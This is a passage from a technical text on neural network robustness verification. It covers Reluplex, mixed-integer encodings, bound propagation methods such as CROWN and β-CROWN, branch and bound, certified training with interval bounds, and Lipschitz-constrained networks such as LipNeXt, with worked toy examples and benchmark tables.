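*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. Some values may break their limits at first, and the algorithm repairs one violation at a time, using the linear equations to update the other variables. It stops when no violations are left, or when it finds one it can't repair, which proves the problem has no solution.

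Reluplex treats the input h and output r of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily lets r differ from ReLU(h). It first repairs variables that violate their bounds, then ReLUs where r and ReLU(h) still differ. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one copy with h ≥ 0 and r = h, and another with h ≤ 0 and r = 0. Delaying the split matters because a general-purpose solver treats each ReLU as an either-or statement and, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, may end up trying every combination of cases.

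On the toy network at ε = 1.5, one possible run starts with every input at 0, where the margin m is 2.5. The query requires m ≤ 0, so the program raises r1 to 2.5, which brings m to 0. But h1 is still 0, so the program moves x1 to 1.5 and x2 to 1, which makes h1 = 2.5. This also changes h2 to 0.5 while r2 is still 0. Setting r2 to 0.5 gives m = −0.5 and leaves no violations. The program has found a counterexample, (1.5, 1), without splitting. At ε = 1, the repairs can't succeed and the program has to split. A counterexample needs r1 + r2 ≥ 2.5, but the sum is at most 2 in every combination of states, so every case ends in a contradiction and the network is robust.

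Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. They first ran it and five other programs on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Two general-purpose solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Real safety rules took much longer to check. One rule limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved that 41 networks obey this rule, which took about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. For another rule, it found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table the network was meant to replace.

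The time needed also rises steeply with the radius. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

### Mixed-integer programming

A verifier can also hand the case distinctions to a general optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start from limits l ≤ h ≤ u that hold for a ReLU's input throughout the perturbation set. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and the program can write r = h. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and r = 0. Only a ReLU with l < 0 < u is undecided. For each of these, the program adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

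r ≥ 0,  r ≥ h,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ h − l·(1 − a).

The second and fourth inequalities force r = h when a = 1, and the first and third force r = 0 when a = 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, so finding the smallest margin under them resolves the query.

Because stable ReLUs need no such variable, the total size of a network says little about the cost. These are averages over test inputs from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1:

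| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, trained on PGD counterexamples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One layer of 500 units, trained with another kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

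The smallest network took the longest. It had almost as many undecided ReLUs as one nearly a hundred times its size, and the program couldn't rule out any of the wrong classes in advance.

For the network in the first row, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test input was robust. The true robust accuracy is 95.62%, between the 94.18% that an earlier method had certified and the 95.89% that had withstood PGD. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by much more for a network of the same design trained for larger perturbations. At a radius of 0.4, that network's robust accuracy was 60.78% under PGD, but the true figure was 51.02%.

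The largest network tested, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 units. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the inputs, but the network misclassified 72.93% of unaltered pictures.

### Why some queries stay out of reach

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, as a counterexample is. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for solving every case of one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

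Katz and colleagues proved the hardness by building a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses, each of which offers three conditions on yes-or-no variables, and the task is to satisfy at least one condition in every clause. Write the three conditions as numbers q1, q2 and q3, each 0 or 1. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. Adding up these outputs for n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any network's output reaches a given value would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly too.

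Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. One gap was the unproven assumption that if a counterexample exists, there is one with few enough digits to check quickly. They instead guess the state of each ReLU, rather than the input, and then solve one linear program. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, but takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

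Having few inputs doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the related question of whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. Under standard assumptions, it rules out any method whose running time grows explosively only with the number of inputs and moderately with the size of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites work by Soltanalian in which exact verification remains hard even when every weight receives a little random noise, so the hard cases are not just finely tuned constructions.

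These results all concern the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular query will take. The MNIST times show how much that varies between networks of the same design. An evaluator should still plan for some queries that no available tool will finish.

### Interval bounds

Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum.

Interval analysis is the cheapest way to do this. It gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the formulas are

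lower = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b,  upper = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights, W⁻ keeps the negative ones, and l and u are the limits on x. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit by 0.

In the toy network at ε = 1, both h1 and h2 range from −2 to 2, so r1 and r2 range from 0 to 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, but a negative lower bound doesn't prove robustness. The bound combines r1 = 2 with r2 = 2, which no single input can produce, because r1 = 2 needs x2 = 1 and r2 = 2 needs x2 = −1. Intervals don't capture that r1 and r2 depend on the same inputs.

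The error from looser bounds grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the tighter bounds inside MNIST networks with intervals to save memory. The output limits shifted by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 with six layers. The wider limits were still valid, but too wide to prove robustness for any realistic margin.

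### The triangle relaxation

The mixed-integer encoding becomes much easier if the variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a then leaves three inequalities for an undecided ReLU:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ h,  r ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of r against h, these lines enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. A linear program over such triangles allows every combination of values the network can produce, plus some that no input produces. Its smallest margin is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum, though the bound may be loose.

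With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines for the toy network are r1 ≤ h1/2 + 1 and r2 ≤ h2/2 + 1. Adding them gives

r1 + r2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

so the margin is at least −0.5. The bound improves on the interval result because x2 cancels, but it still fails to prove the property. At (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, while the relaxation lets each output 1.5. For a general radius the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, which is positive for ε below about 0.833.

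### CROWN

Solving a linear program for every query is slow, and the solvers make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), the hardware used to train networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which needs no solver. CROWN bounds each undecided ReLU with just two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is r = α·h, with some slope α between 0 and 1.

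The algorithm starts from the margin and works back towards the input:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output by one of its lines. To keep a valid lower bound, use the upper line where the coefficient is negative and the lower line where it is positive.
3. Express the ReLU inputs through the outputs of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs are left.

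This gives a bound of the form m(x) ≥ A·x + c. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around the original input x⁽⁰⁾ is

A·x⁽⁰⁾ + c − ε·‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball and the square root of the sum of their squares for an ℓ2 ball. In the toy network at ε = 1, both ReLU outputs have a coefficient of −1, so both upper lines apply. The linear function is 0.5 − x1, with a minimum of −0.5, the same result as the linear program. Under the ℓ2 norm, the method certifies the toy network up to a radius of about 1.04, although the network is robust up to 1.25.

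CROWN needs the limits l and u for every ReLU before it can draw any lines. It computes them by treating each ReLU's input as the network's output and running the same backward pass. The method also handles smooth functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid, because it needs only one line above the curve and one below it. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, Zhang and colleagues computed a bound in about a minute on one processor core.

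### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers go forward through the network and carry along a geometric shape that contains every value a layer can produce. A zonotope is a shape of the form

centre + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + …,

where each g is a fixed vector and each e can be any number from −1 to 1. Different parts of the network can share the same e, so the shape records dependencies that intervals lose. For the toy network at ε = 1, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, which gives h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2. An undecided ReLU adds a new term for its own uncertainty, so that r1 becomes h1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and r2 becomes h2/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4. Their sum is e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4. It is at most 3, and the margin is again at least −0.5.

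A star set has the same form, but its coefficients can obey any linear inequalities instead of each running from −1 to 1. This makes an exact analysis possible, because whenever a ReLU is undecided, the program can cut the star in two, with h ≥ 0 in one part and h ≤ 0 in the other, and carry both parts forward. The number of stars may grow exponentially, so tools also offer approximate versions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists two tools built on star sets, nnenum and NNV, and two built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT. NNV's exact mode can return the complete set of counterexamples. For the toy network at ε = 1.5, that set is a strip along the right edge of the box with a small triangle at each end. An engineer learns more from the complete set than from a single counterexample, because the set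 shows which conditions lead to the error.

### Optimising the slopes

The lower line r ≥ α·h is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1, but the choice affects how tight the bound is. Take a single ReLU in the function

g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2, with x between −1 and 1.

The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0. The lower bound is −x/2 + 0.2 with α = 0 and x/2 + 0.2 with α = 1, and both fall to −0.3. With α = 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0.2.

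The original CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every step gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time.

With the limits l and u held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program over triangles. However, α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes that determine l and u in the earlier layers. This can narrow the limits and so shrink the triangles, which a linear program with fixed limits can't do. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives this as the reason α-CROWN's developers did not use a linear-programming solver to tighten bounds.

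Slope optimisation has no effect in the toy network. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so only their upper lines matter, and those have no free slope. The limits on the ReLUs' inputs, −2ε and 2ε, are already exact, so optimisation can't tighten them.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u. A method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region therefore can't give tighter bounds than the triangles do for the same l and u, however long it runs. Hadi Salman and others named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

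In the toy network, this barrier appears at radii from about 0.833 up to 1.25, where the network is robust but no relaxation of this kind can prove it. At ε = 1, for example, the outputs of the two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, but the triangles allow a sum of 3 because they bound each ReLU separately.

Some verifiers overcome the barrier by using inequalities that link several ReLUs. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) names kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA as strong examples. In the toy network, adding r1 + r2 ≤ 2 to the triangles would be enough to complete the proof. In a large network, useful inequalities are hard to find because there are so many possible groups of ReLUs.

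### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is another way past the barrier. It first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If that bound isn't positive, it splits the query into two cases and bounds each, then keeps splitting any case whose bound still isn't positive. The property is proved once every case has a positive bound. The search also ends if it finds a counterexample.

For the toy network at ε = 1, two successive ReLU splits are enough:

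| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | Split the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | 0.5 | Proven |
| First ReLU active | −0.5 | Split the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | 0.5 | Proven |
| Both active | 0.5 | Proven |

If the first ReLU is inactive, r1 = 0. The second ReLU's output is at most h2/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If the first is active, r1 = h1, and the lower bound on the margin becomes 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. This falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), so the program splits the second ReLU as well. The margin is then 2.5 − h1 if the second is inactive and 2.5 − 2·x1 if both are active, and it is at least 0.5 in either case. These three cases cover the whole box, which proves the property.

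The same calculation works at every radius below 1.25. The methods compare as follows on this network:

| Method | Bound at ε = 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation, CROWN or zonotopes | −0.5 | about 0.833 |
| Relaxation with ReLU splits, or an exact encoding | 0.5 | 1.25 |

ReLU splits help only if the bounding method keeps track of dependencies. Interval analysis would still give −1.5 in the case where both ReLUs are active, because it bounds h1 and h2 separately, each by 2. Interval analysis can prove robustness by splitting the input box instead. Halving the range of x2 three times gives eight strips, each with a lower bound of 0.25.

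Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. For an image with 3,072 input values, halving the range of each value once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split ReLUs instead. They estimate how much splitting each ReLU would raise the bound, then split the one with the highest estimate.

### Split constraints in β-CROWN

A split adds a constraint such as h ≥ 0, but CROWN takes its final minimum over the whole ball, including inputs that violate the constraint. Early versions of branch and bound therefore solved a linear program for each case. Xu and colleagues replaced most of these with α-CROWN on a GPU and report a speedup of about 30 times over a basic version. They also found that bounds that ignore the constraints can leave the search incomplete. For example, one split may require a ReLU to be active and another may require a second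 ReLU to be inactive, when no input satisfies both. This case is empty and can be discarded, but its bound may stay negative however many splits follow, so they kept linear programs to detect such cases.

β-CROWN builds the constraints into the bound. Suppose L(x) is a lower bound on the margin in a case where h(x) ≥ 0. For any number β ≥ 0,

L(x) − β·h(x) ≤ L(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

The minimum of the left side over the whole ball is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. β is a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes violations of the constraint, and the program optimizes it by gradient ascent along with the slopes. For a split with h(x) ≤ 0, the program adds β·h(x) instead. If every ReLU is decided and no input in the ball satisfies the case's constraints, suitable multipliers raise the bound without limit, which closes the case.

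For example, in the case x ≥ 0, the ReLU in g is active and g(x) = x/2 + 0.2. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this expression has a minimum of −0.3, at x = −1, which is outside the case. With β = 0.5, the bound becomes x/2 + 0.2 − x/2 = 0.2, the exact minimum of g in this case. In the toy network, the best β is 0 in every case, because the worst points already satisfy the constraints.

Since the calculation now consists of matrix multiplications, a GPU can process many cases together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands at once. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, also gained Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a case that are already proven. Its developers, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, say that it cut total running time by over half on one group of control problems.

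### Cutting planes and smooth functions

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real behaviour of the network but rules out some of the false combinations a relaxation allows. An example is r1 + r2 ≤ 2 in the toy network. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, so a GPU can use them without a linear-programming solver.

BICCOS derives cuts from the search itself. When branch and bound proves a case, no counterexample can have that combination of ReLU states. With a1 and a2 as the on-off variables of two ReLUs, a proof of the case "first active, second inactive" gives the cut

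a1 + (1 − a2) ≤ 1,

which excludes exactly that combination. In the toy network at ε = 1, the case "first inactive" has a bound of 0.5, and by symmetry so does "second inactive". Any counterexample would have to have both ReLUs active. Adding these two facts to the original query leaves only the case with margin 2.5 − 2·x1, and the proof needs no further split. On large networks, a fact learned in one branch can save work in thousands of others.

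GenBaB extends branching to functions other than ReLU. A sigmoid has no active or inactive state, so GenBaB divides the sigmoid's input range instead. If the input runs from −2 to 2, it might treat −2 to 0 and 0 to 2 separately, with tighter bounding lines on each half. A ReLU is exactly linear in both cases after one split, but a sigmoid never becomes exactly linear, so the search has no fixed number of cases after which it must end.

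### What size of network is within reach

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at a few million neurons. That figure means little without the radius and the training method. At a very small radius, almost every ReLU is stable even in a large network, but a few hundred unstable ReLUs in a small network can be too many for an exact method to handle.

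Memory is a separate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights take up about 4 GB. Running CROWN on 2,048 inputs at once needed about 27 GB on one GPU, or 13.5 GB on each of two. This experiment measured memory and did not show that a useful network of that width can be certified. In another test, they split the weights of ResNet-large, a CIFAR-100 network, across two GPUs and completed a proof with β-CROWN and branch and bound. During branch and bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes of individual neurons, so storing the weights more efficiently has a limited effect.

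The annual verification competition allows at most six hours for all the queries in one benchmark, for example 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images could take up to 25 days on one machine. Certified accuracy for large networks is therefore often measured on a sample of the test set, and the sampling error should be reported.

### Choosing a method

An evaluator should run an attack first, since an input with a known counterexample needs no proof. It also helps to try bounds that are quick to compute before slower ones. NNV searches for counterexamples, then tries loose approximations, and runs an exact analysis only if those fail. Tjeng and colleagues applied the same idea to individual ReLUs. They computed interval limits first and solved a linear program only if those limits left a ReLU undecided, which more than halved the average time per input.

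| Network | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few inputs, such as sensor readings | Linear bounds with cuts of the input box, or star sets | There are few directions to cut |
| Few undecided ReLUs | Mixed-integer programming with limits from α-CROWN | The search is short and the answer exact |
| ReLU image classifier | β-CROWN with ReLU splits on a GPU | Thousands of cases run in parallel |
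| Smooth functions such as sigmoid | CROWN, then splits in the style of GenBaB | The on-off encoding doesn't apply |
| A network trained with interval bounds | Intervals | Training has already made them tight |
| Too large for repeated bounding | One pass of CROWN or intervals | Some inputs will stay open |

These are starting points, because the number of undecided ReLUs is unknown until a program has computed the limits. One pass of CROWN on ten or twenty inputs gives that number, which predicts how much computation the proof will need better than network size does.

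### Reading "unknown" and "timeout"

Tool output can be confusing because the query describes a counterexample. As Ladner and colleagues explain, "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proven. "Sat" means that the tool found a counterexample.

An "unknown" result usually comes from an incomplete method whose lower bound was not positive. Running the same calculation for longer won't help, as *Beta-CROWN* notes of plain CROWN. At ε = 1, CROWN will return "unknown" for the toy network on any computer, although the network is robust. The remedy is a tighter method, such as one that adds splits. The bound is a poor measure of how weak a network is. Intervals gave a lower bound of −1.5 and triangles gave −0.5 for a network whose true smallest margin is 0.5.

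"Timeout" means that the verifier was still searching when its time limit expired. More time or a faster GPU may settle the query, but the number of open cases can also keep growing. A complete verifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete, so its certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the limit and the hardware.

Either answer means the input counts toward the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If stronger attacks and tighter bounds don't settle the question, the evaluator can try a smaller radius. CROWN fails on the toy network at ε = 1 but certifies it at 0.8, and a proof at a smaller radius may be enough for the application. Repeating the query at different radii brackets the largest safe radius. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues found that it lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

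## Training networks that can be certified

When a network is trained without certification in mind, usually no verifier can certify it at a useful radius, often because the network is not robust at that radius. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained an ordinary network that misclassified only 0.65% of the MNIST digits. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 raised its error rate to 99.57%.

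Adversarial training removes most of the counterexamples that PGD can find, but the network usually stays hard to verify. In the mixed-integer experiments on MNIST, verification queries took about 39 times as long on a network trained on PGD counterexamples as on one of the same design trained with linear-programming bounds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network kept 57.70% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, while the best certified accuracy was 9.54%, at a radius of 1/255 and on downscaled images.

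Some of that gap may consist of counterexamples that the attacks missed. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a "two". The rest comes from loose bounds and unfinished searches. A developer can reduce both by choosing different weights, which is called certified training.

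### How the weights affect the bound

Suppose the toy network multiplies x2 by a weight w between 0 and 1, which training can adjust:

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + w·x2) − ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The smallest margin in the box is 2.5 − 2ε for every such w, so w does not affect the true robustness. But the interval bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + w)ε. At ε = 1, the bound is −1.5 for w = 1, 0.1 for w = 0.2, and 0.5 for w = 0, where it equals the smallest margin.

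Adversarial training wouldn't change w here. At the worst point, (1, 0), the margin is 0.5 whatever w is, so the loss there doesn't depend on w. The interval bound does, and training on it pushes w towards 0. This makes the proof easy, but a network with w = 0 doesn't use x2, so accuracy falls if x2 helps to tell the classes apart.

### Interval bound propagation training

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the interval analysis that verifiers use as their cheapest bound. Gowal and colleagues made it part of training. For each training picture, the program does the following:

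1. It propagates the box through the layers, as a verifier does, to get a lower and an upper limit for every score.
2. It takes the worst-case scores, which are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class.
3. It computes the cross-entropy of these scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it, usually together with the loss on the unaltered picture.

Suppose the limits lie 0.6 above and below each of the cat picture's scores of 4.1, 3.2 and 0.5. The worst-case scores are then 3.5 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 1.1 for "fox". These raise the cross-entropy from 0.36 to 0.89, and no allowed change to the picture can push it higher. Researchers call this upper limit the verified loss.

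The total loss is

L = κ · CE(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, where the two terms are equal. Gowal and colleagues then gradually lower κ, typically to 1/2, while raising ε to its target. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary because starting with a full-sized box makes the limits on an untrained network's outputs so wide that training becomes unstable. Training to a final radius larger than the test radius sometimes gives better results.

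They also tighten the bound at the last layer by directly bounding the difference between two scores, such as those for "dog" and "cat". This avoids part of the error that comes from bounding each score separately, since the upper limit for "dog" and the lower limit for "cat" may require different values in the previous layer, which no single picture can produce.

IBP trains networks quickly. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. An earlier certified method based on linear relaxations took two minutes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 21.78% to 32.04%, counting inputs as failures when verification was inconclusive.

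The networks adapted to the bound used in training. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of the test images, almost as many as the mixed-integer solver. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with intervals certifying 44.12% and the solver 50.02%, so it was still worth running a slower verifier after training.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks can be trained with tight bounds such as CROWN, but De Palma and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which tighter bounds made the loss harder to minimise. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods.

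CROWN illustrates one likely cause. In its original form, it uses r ≥ h as the lower line for an undecided ReLU when the upper limit is further from zero than the lower limit, and r ≥ 0 otherwise. For the function ReLU(h) − 0.75·h, with h between −1 and u, CROWN gives a lower bound of about −0.75 when u is just below 1. When u is just above 1, the other line applies and the bound jumps to −0.25. Interval analysis gives −0.75·u on both sides, which is no tighter but changes smoothly. Training follows slopes, and the slopes on either side of u = 1 don't reflect the jump.

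CROWN-IBP compromises between interval bounds and CROWN, using intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final output. It may shift to pure intervals as training goes on. A bound that takes little compute lets a developer train larger networks and try more settings.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

An attack underestimates the worst loss in the box, and interval bounds overestimate it:

loss at the attack's point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

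Networks trained on the left side are hard to verify, while those trained only on the right side are easy to verify but often inaccurate. More recent methods aim for something in between.

SABR, which Müller and others introduced in 2023, runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point it found. The small box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts it where necessary to keep it inside the full box. In the toy network at ε = 1, suppose the attack returns (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The small box is then centred on (0.9, 0), and its interval bound on the margin is 0.3. The true minimum is 0.5, and the full box gives a bound of −1.5. SABR therefore penalises the network much less for the looseness of intervals. But the small box leaves out most of the perturbation set, so a low SABR loss does not prove that the network is robust, and the developer still has to run a verifier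 after training.

MTL-IBP, one of three methods that De Palma and colleagues propose, simply averages the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · CE(scores at the attack's point) + α · CE(worst-case interval scores).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is IBP training without the term for unaltered pictures. For the toy network at ε = 1, the attack's loss is 0.47 and the verified loss is 1.70, so α = 0.1 gives about 0.60. Only the second term pushes w down, with a strength set by α. The best α depends on the verifier the developer will use afterwards, and a less precise verifier needs a larger α.

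Of the other two methods in the paper, one mixes the scores before computing the loss and the other averages the logarithms of the losses. All three methods performed well, as did SABR. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the exact formula matters less than having one setting that can move the loss all the way from the attack's value to the verified one. Approximating the true worst-case loss more closely did not always produce better networks.

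### Six networks and their timeouts

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six networks for Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. CNN-7 is the convolutional network usually used for tests in this field, and the wide version has more units per layer. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

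| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
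| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these alone used about 830 hours of computing. Any of the inputs in those queries may be robust, so if the verifier settled all the other queries, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the figure in the last column.

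These figures don't establish which network in each pair is more robust, because the ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap in all three pairs. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below that of CNN-7, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, a range that contains the whole range for CNN-7. The figures do show which network α,β-CROWN can certify more often within the limit, which may matter more to a buyer who needs certificates.

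The benchmark contains only 60 of these queries, which Kaulen selected by running time. For each network, he drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. A tool's success rate on them therefore does not estimate any network's certified accuracy.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Another approach makes the proof almost free by limiting how fast the scores can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant K, under the ℓ2 norm, if

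|g(x') − g(x)| ≤ K · ‖x' − x‖₂ for all x and x'.

Suppose the margin at x is m(x) > 0 and its Lipschitz constant is at most K. Then at any x' within distance ε,

m(x') ≥ m(x) − K·ε,

which is positive whenever ε < m(x)/K. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore m(x)/K. With several classes, one can bound the difference between the correct score and each other score separately and take the smallest radius. If the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant 1, each such difference has a constant of at most √2. For the cat picture, with a margin of 0.9, this would certify a radius of about 0.64. The program needs only the scores and a constant that it has computed once.

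One can find K by multiplying the layers' constants. In the toy network, the first layer multiplies every distance by √2, a ReLU never increases distances, and the last step multiplies them by at most √2. The product is 2, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This is the exact ℓ2 radius, which CROWN underestimated at about 1.04.

The product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In an ordinary network, each layer stretches some directions more than others, and consecutive layers may not stretch the same direction most, so the product can overestimate the total stretch. If it overestimates by a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 layers, the certified radius comes out about 3,300 times too small. Designers therefore build these networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances.

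### LipNeXt

Orthogonal matrices are awkward to train because an ordinary training step leaves them no longer orthogonal. Most earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights at every step, which is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. It approximates this rotation with a few matrix products, and once per pass through the data it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

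An image network also has to combine neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some channels, which can't increase distances either.

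These are its main results without extra training data:

| Data | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 36/255 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 108/255 | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
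| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet rows for the two radii come from separately trained networks, so no single network has both 57.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

Size explains part of the progress. On ImageNet at 36/255, BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6%, and 40.7% when artificially generated pictures were added to its training data. LipNeXt used no generated pictures and reached 41.2%, only half a point more, with about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's design also seems to help. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 45.9%, against 42.5% for a BRONet of similar size.

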